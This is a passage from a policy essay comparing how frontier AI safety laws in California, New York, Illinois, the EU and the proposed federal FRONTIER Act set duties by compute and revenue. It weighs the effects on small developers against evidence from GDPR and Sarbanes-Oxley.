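A subsidy that pays only for safety work helps its recipient less in the race than cheap computing does. The UK institute's Alignment Project pays for research that many developers can use, and has £27 million in funding and 60 projects in its first round. Even safety subsidies could intensify competition slightly, because in the model the prize is worth more when a disaster is less likely.

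In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen suggests giving developers a discount on computing if they pass a safety audit. He calls such conditional support "probably much better" than simply changing prices. The full paper leaves these contracts for future research, so his claim is a reasonable conjecture rather than a result of the model.

An audit also avoids a problem with giving developers free computing only for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is harder to distinguish from work on capabilities. Some research is both. A government would therefore struggle to check how a developer used its free computing, whereas an auditor examines the result. Gan's model includes only one regulated laboratory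 and represents its rivals with a deadline, so it doesn't cover small entrants either.

The audit discount could easily favour large developers, because they can prepare for an audit more cheaply relative to their size and they buy the most computing. In the earlier example, the small laboratory spent $8 million a year running its models and the large one spent $8 billion. A 5% discount would be worth $400,000 to the small laboratory and $400 million to the large one. The small laboratory would also have to pay for its tests before it received anything. A government that wanted to help small firms could instead pay for their first audit and then give a flat grant to every developer that passed. A grant of $400,000 would more than cover the $250,000 cost of the shared suite and give a large laboratory almost no advantage.

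## Laws that set duties by size, and what earlier regulation did to small firms

A government can also protect small developers by leaving them out of the law. California did this in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said it wanted to learn about risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The EU's earlier AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the state laws with a national one.

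### Five laws compared

| Law | Developers it covers | Duties of all of them | Extra duties of the larger ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A short report at each release; incident reports within 15 days | Above $500m annual revenue: a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same, if the model has a link to New York; academic research is exempt | The same report; incident reports within 72 hours | Above $500m: as in California, plus registration every two years and a fee |
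| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | The same report; incident reports within 72 hours | Above $500m: as in California, plus yearly registration and a fee from 2027; the framework and a yearly independent audit start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Those that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; open-source models are exempt from the first two | Above 10^25 FLOP: evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with no open-source exemption |
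| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours | Large: a framework, a yearly audit, registration and a fee. Very large: also a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The New York row is based on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and the Illinois row is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

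In California, the short report covers seven simple items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer can include them in documents it already publishes. Gluck lists summaries of risk assessments as a duty of every frontier developer, but the statute requires them only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company could write the short report in a day, while a risk assessment could take months.

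The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The first covers any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold. A "large" developer must also have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Published accounts of these tiers disagree, partly because the bill changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June version with a single revenue threshold of $500 million and audits every six months for every company above it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that duties would depend on what a system can do, and that companies using other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. But the July text sets its tiers by compute, revenue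 and spending, and a company that never trains a frontier model isn't in any of them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the same tiers as the text.

The bill is not law. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Democrats take control of the responsible committee in January (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses with the old Congress, so the tiers could change again.

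### Three developers

At the chip speed and $3 an hour assumed earlier, a training run that reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $21 million, and one that reaches the 10^26 threshold costs about $208 million. A developer covered by the American laws has therefore spent a great deal, even if it has earned very little.

The next table covers only duties that come with developing a model. Its third laboratory has annual revenue of $10 million and spends $800 million a year on development.

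| | Startup using another firm's model | Small laboratory below 10^25 FLOP | Laboratory above 10^26 FLOP with little revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | None | None | Short report and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | None | The four basic duties, or two if the model is open source | The basic duties and all the extra ones |
| FRONTIER Act | None | None | Lowest tier |

The startup might still have duties that depend on how it uses AI. If it sells software that ranks job applicants in Europe, for example, the AI Act treats the product as high-risk whoever trained the model.

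The American laws add the compute from fine-tuning to that of the original training, so a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP produces another frontier model, even if the extra training takes only a few hours. Under California's statute, this doesn't make the startup a frontier developer, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The wording in Illinois and in the federal bill is less explicit. It probably means the same thing, but a clear exemption for fine-tuners would save many small companies the cost of legal advice.

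A small laboratory has no duties under the American laws, however dangerous its model is. In Europe it must at least publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

Europe expects the third laboratory to do the same kinds of safety work as the largest companies. In California, it can release its model with a short report and no safety framework, although it must still report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

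Under the FRONTIER Act, the company stays in the lowest tier because its three-year revenue is $30 million, despite its $2.4 billion in spending. If it earned $20 million a year, it would pass $50 million over three years and need a yearly audit. An audit costing $1.6 million, the earlier estimate for six evaluators over four months, would take 8% of its annual revenue but only 0.2% of its annual development spending. A revenue test can therefore exempt a company that could easily afford the work.

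### Where the thresholds fail

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies hold back to stay just below a threshold. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. It would need $25 million in additional revenue to cover them, so a company expecting $510 million would earn more by stopping at the $500 million threshold. But a company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, so the cliff is a bigger problem for companies that grow slowly.

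The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because developers plan their training runs in advance. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and lose little performance. But it couldn't avoid the law by splitting training into stages, because later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

Fast growth creates the opposite problem, because California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that grew from $100 million to $3 billion in one year would not owe the heavier duties until the following year. The delay gives the company time to build a safety programme, but its model may first reach millions of people during that time.

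The FRONTIER Act has a larger gap for well-funded companies with few sales. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. Dropping the revenue test would fix this without affecting ordinary startups, which don't spend $1 billion on AI development in three years. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a rich parent company that owns its laboratory directly. California's definition includes both direct and indirect control.

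Thresholds also become outdated as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. California's legislature anticipated this and wrote that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would protect small developers from new duties, but it would leave Congress to act if models below the thresholds became dangerous.

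An exempt company may still have to give its customers the same assurances as a larger one. Airia, which sells AI governance software and so has an interest in this being true, claims that duties under the Illinois law will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". The law itself puts no such duty on customers, but a bank that has seen a large supplier's audit report could reasonably ask a small supplier for one too. A small supplier that can't afford an audit could lose the contract despite being exempt.

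### Different state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three state laws use the same core template, and the texts of the laws support this. The compute and revenue thresholds are identical, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead describe the laws as an emerging "patchwork", and Illinois did add audits that the other two states don't require.

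The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. If a framework costs $500,000 and each state's separate filing costs $20,000 (both assumed), complying in ten states costs $700,000. If every state required a different framework, the total would be $5.2 million. Current state laws are much closer to the first case, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own. For a company with less than $500 million in revenue, the states differ mainly in their reporting deadlines.

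The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would remove even these differences by stopping states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, so a state could still add stricter requirements.

### Too few auditors

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor that has employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. Few organisations meet these conditions. If eight companies each needed the six-person, four-month team priced above, they would need 16 person-years of work annually, about as much as Apollo Research's whole staff could provide. Fifty companies would need 100 person-years.

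A shortage of auditors would hurt small developers even if the law exempted them from mandatory audits. The largest laboratories could reserve the best auditors and push up the price for a startup that wanted a voluntary audit to satisfy a customer. Extending mandatory audits to smaller companies would make the shortage worse.

California avoided a shortage of auditors by dropping the audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should apply the law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage more directly, by giving very large developers at least a year to hire a verifier after the government first licenses one with room for new clients. It would also make licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which should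 make the work easier to insure, and require a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers there were and whether they could meet demand. But the bill's ordinary compliance audit, which would apply to both large and very large developers, would begin a year after the bill became law, whether or not auditors had room for new clients.

The amount of work also depends on what the auditor checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor checks each year whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that promises less leaves less to check. Government minimum standards for frameworks would limit how little a developer could promise. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

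### Do the rules burden rivals?

Critics accuse large laboratories of supporting safety laws because the cost will hurt smaller competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Supporters reply that the laws cover only companies that can afford the work and require little or nothing of the rest. Reading the laws can settle part of this dispute, because their effect on competition does not depend on their supporters' motives.

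SB 53 gives little support to the accusation that it was meant to burden smaller companies. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several technology and business associations among its opponents. To meet the opponents' concerns, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold greatly benefited companies with, for example, $200 million in revenue, and lawmakers who wanted to burden such companies would have kept the lower one.

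The reply is well supported in the three states, where the $5 million a year assumed earlier for the heavier duties is at most 1% of revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. A large developer under the FRONTIER Act could have much less revenue, but it must have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on development, so the same duties would cost at most 1.5% of that spending.

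A European laboratory that has just crossed 10^25 FLOP has a better case for complaint than any company in California, even though the European Commission's code of practice allows smaller companies some simpler ways to comply. The European threshold is ten times lower than California's and has no revenue test. A $5 million programme would cost about a quarter as much as a final training run of 10^25 FLOP. The Future Society's much lower estimate would bring this to about 5%, but it assumes the laboratory already has a safety team.

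Large laboratories could also gain influence through the standards that the laws refer to. California requires a company's safety framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The largest laboratories have published the most detailed safety practices, so they will probably shape that consensus. A newly covered company might then be compared with procedures designed for a staff of thousands. The statute limits this risk by requiring the company only to describe its approach and follow it. The critics would have a stronger case if a regulator or auditor treated the largest laboratories' methods as a minimum.

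Auditors could have a similar effect, because many people with experience in frontier safety gained it at the large laboratories. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but a verifier who once worked at a large laboratory could still judge a small company by that laboratory's practices.

### Evidence from data protection

Nobody has yet measured how the frontier AI laws affect small developers, but economists have studied older regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, is a useful comparison because it covers companies of almost every size. Those with fewer than 250 employees are exempt only from some record-keeping, with many exceptions.

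*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. At the companies more exposed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Profits fell almost twice as much as the average at small technology companies, while large ones were mostly unaffected. This fits the fixed-cost argument, but the comparison assumes that exposed and unexposed industries would otherwise have developed in the same way.

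In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the law's effect on the outside technology companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained much of the share. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

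This result is the best available evidence that customers can burden small firms in ways the law itself does not. A website owner worried about liability may prefer a supplier with a large legal department, even if a smaller supplier complies equally well. A small AI developer could lose customers in the same way, and large companies could benefit from such a law without having lobbied for it.

Investors may also react to regulation. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that European technology startups received fewer rounds of funding, and less money in each, than comparable American ones after the GDPR took effect. AI startups depend on the same kind of investors, but the frontier laws do not cover most of them, whereas the GDPR applied directly to the startups in the study.

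The effect on small apps was larger still. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The study compares the store before and after the law but has no similar store unaffected by it as a control, so other changes in the app market could explain part of the decline.

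Some of these losses came from marginal costs. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. That is a marginal cost, closer to the cost of running a classifier than to the cost of writing a framework.

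### Evidence from audit rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison to mandatory AI audits. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and requires larger ones to have an outside auditor check those controls. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands first received extra time to comply. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

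*Consideration of Key Principles Needed in Addressing Implementation for Smaller Public Companies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2006) compares companies' audit fees for 2004. Among companies that had implemented Section 404, those worth up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid $0.13. But these fees include the ordinary audit, for which small companies also pay relatively more. Within the smallest group, companies that had implemented Section 404 paid $0.35 more per $100 than those that had not, which suggests that Section 404 caused about a third of the gap.

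Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment, comparing companies just above it, which had to comply, with otherwise similar companies just below it, which didn't. Compliance nearly doubled audit fees. It also made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as lawmakers had intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

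Some companies changed their behaviour to stay below the threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that small companies near the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reported more bad news than comparison companies, all of which can keep the value of publicly held shares low. The concern about a regulatory cliff is therefore realistic, at least where growth is slow.

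In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) measured how strongly companies clustered below several such thresholds, and estimated from this that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. These costs were large enough to change how companies behaved, but they explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of American public companies.

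The cost of losing an exemption under Sarbanes-Oxley has fallen since 2004. In a 2025 report on compliance costs, the GAO found that audit fees typically rose by about 13% in the year a company lost its exemption. By then auditors had gained experience, and regulators had told them in 2007 to focus on the greatest risks. The first AI audits in Illinois may also be the most expensive, especially if auditors start without agreed methods. But AI auditors will be able to reuse less of their earlier work, because an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, while a company's accounting controls change slowly.

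The exemption has had costs too. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them had weak controls that they failed to disclose or repair, and the study estimates that this reduced their future earnings by $719 million. It also estimates that share prices were slow to reflect another $935 million in lost value. Both loss estimates depend on a prediction of which companies had hidden problems, so they are less certain than the savings.

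In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission widened the exemption to companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and less than $700 million in publicly held shares. This mainly helped companies such as young biotechnology firms, which raise large sums years before they sell anything. An AI laboratory with billions in funding and no sales gets similar treatment under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The biotechnology firm's shareholders bear most of the risk of bad accounts, but they can at least see that it is exempt and pay less for its shares.

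### Why costs can peak in the middle

The best-known figures on the cost of regulation in general come from *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010), which estimated that federal regulation cost $10,585 per employee at companies with fewer than 20 employees and $7,755 at those with 500 or more. The Congressional Research Service criticised the methods. The largest part of the total came from a cross-country comparison based on opinion surveys about the quality of regulation, so the estimate is weak evidence of what any particular company paid.

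Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used more direct evidence in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They combined records of the occupations at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, and calculated that an average of 1.34% of the wage bill paid for compliance work. The share was low at the smallest workplaces, rose to a peak at about 500 employees and then fell.

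Exemptions and fixed costs together can produce this shape. Very small companies are exempt from many of the rules, while medium-sized ones have to comply without the economies of scale of very large companies. But the study counts only a company's own staff. A small company that hires a consultant would seem to spend less on compliance than it does, so the low figures for small workplaces could be misleading.

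The frontier AI laws should produce a similar peak. If the duties cost $5 million a year and apply only above $500 million in revenue, they cost the $20 million laboratory nothing, a company just above the threshold 1% of its revenue, and a company earning $20 billion 0.025%. Without the exemption, the small laboratory would pay 25%. Companies that have just crossed a threshold are therefore likely to have the strongest complaint, particularly in Europe, where a company can cross it before it has much revenue.

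Lawmakers could flatten this peak by phasing in the most expensive duties. A company that had just passed $500 million could publish a framework in its first year and have an audit every third year until it passed, say, $2 billion. If each audit cost $1.6 million, this schedule would cut the average yearly cost of audits from $1.6 million to about $530,000. It would also reduce demand for auditors, but it would be unwise for a company whose first successful model was among the most dangerous on the market. An incident or a high score on a dangerous-capability test should therefore bring the next audit forward.

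Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley is a weaker guide to how much an exemption is worth. When a small public company has bad financial controls, its own investors bear most of the loss. If an exempt developer's model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, patients bear the loss, and unlike the investors, they could not have avoided the company or demanded a lower price for the risk.
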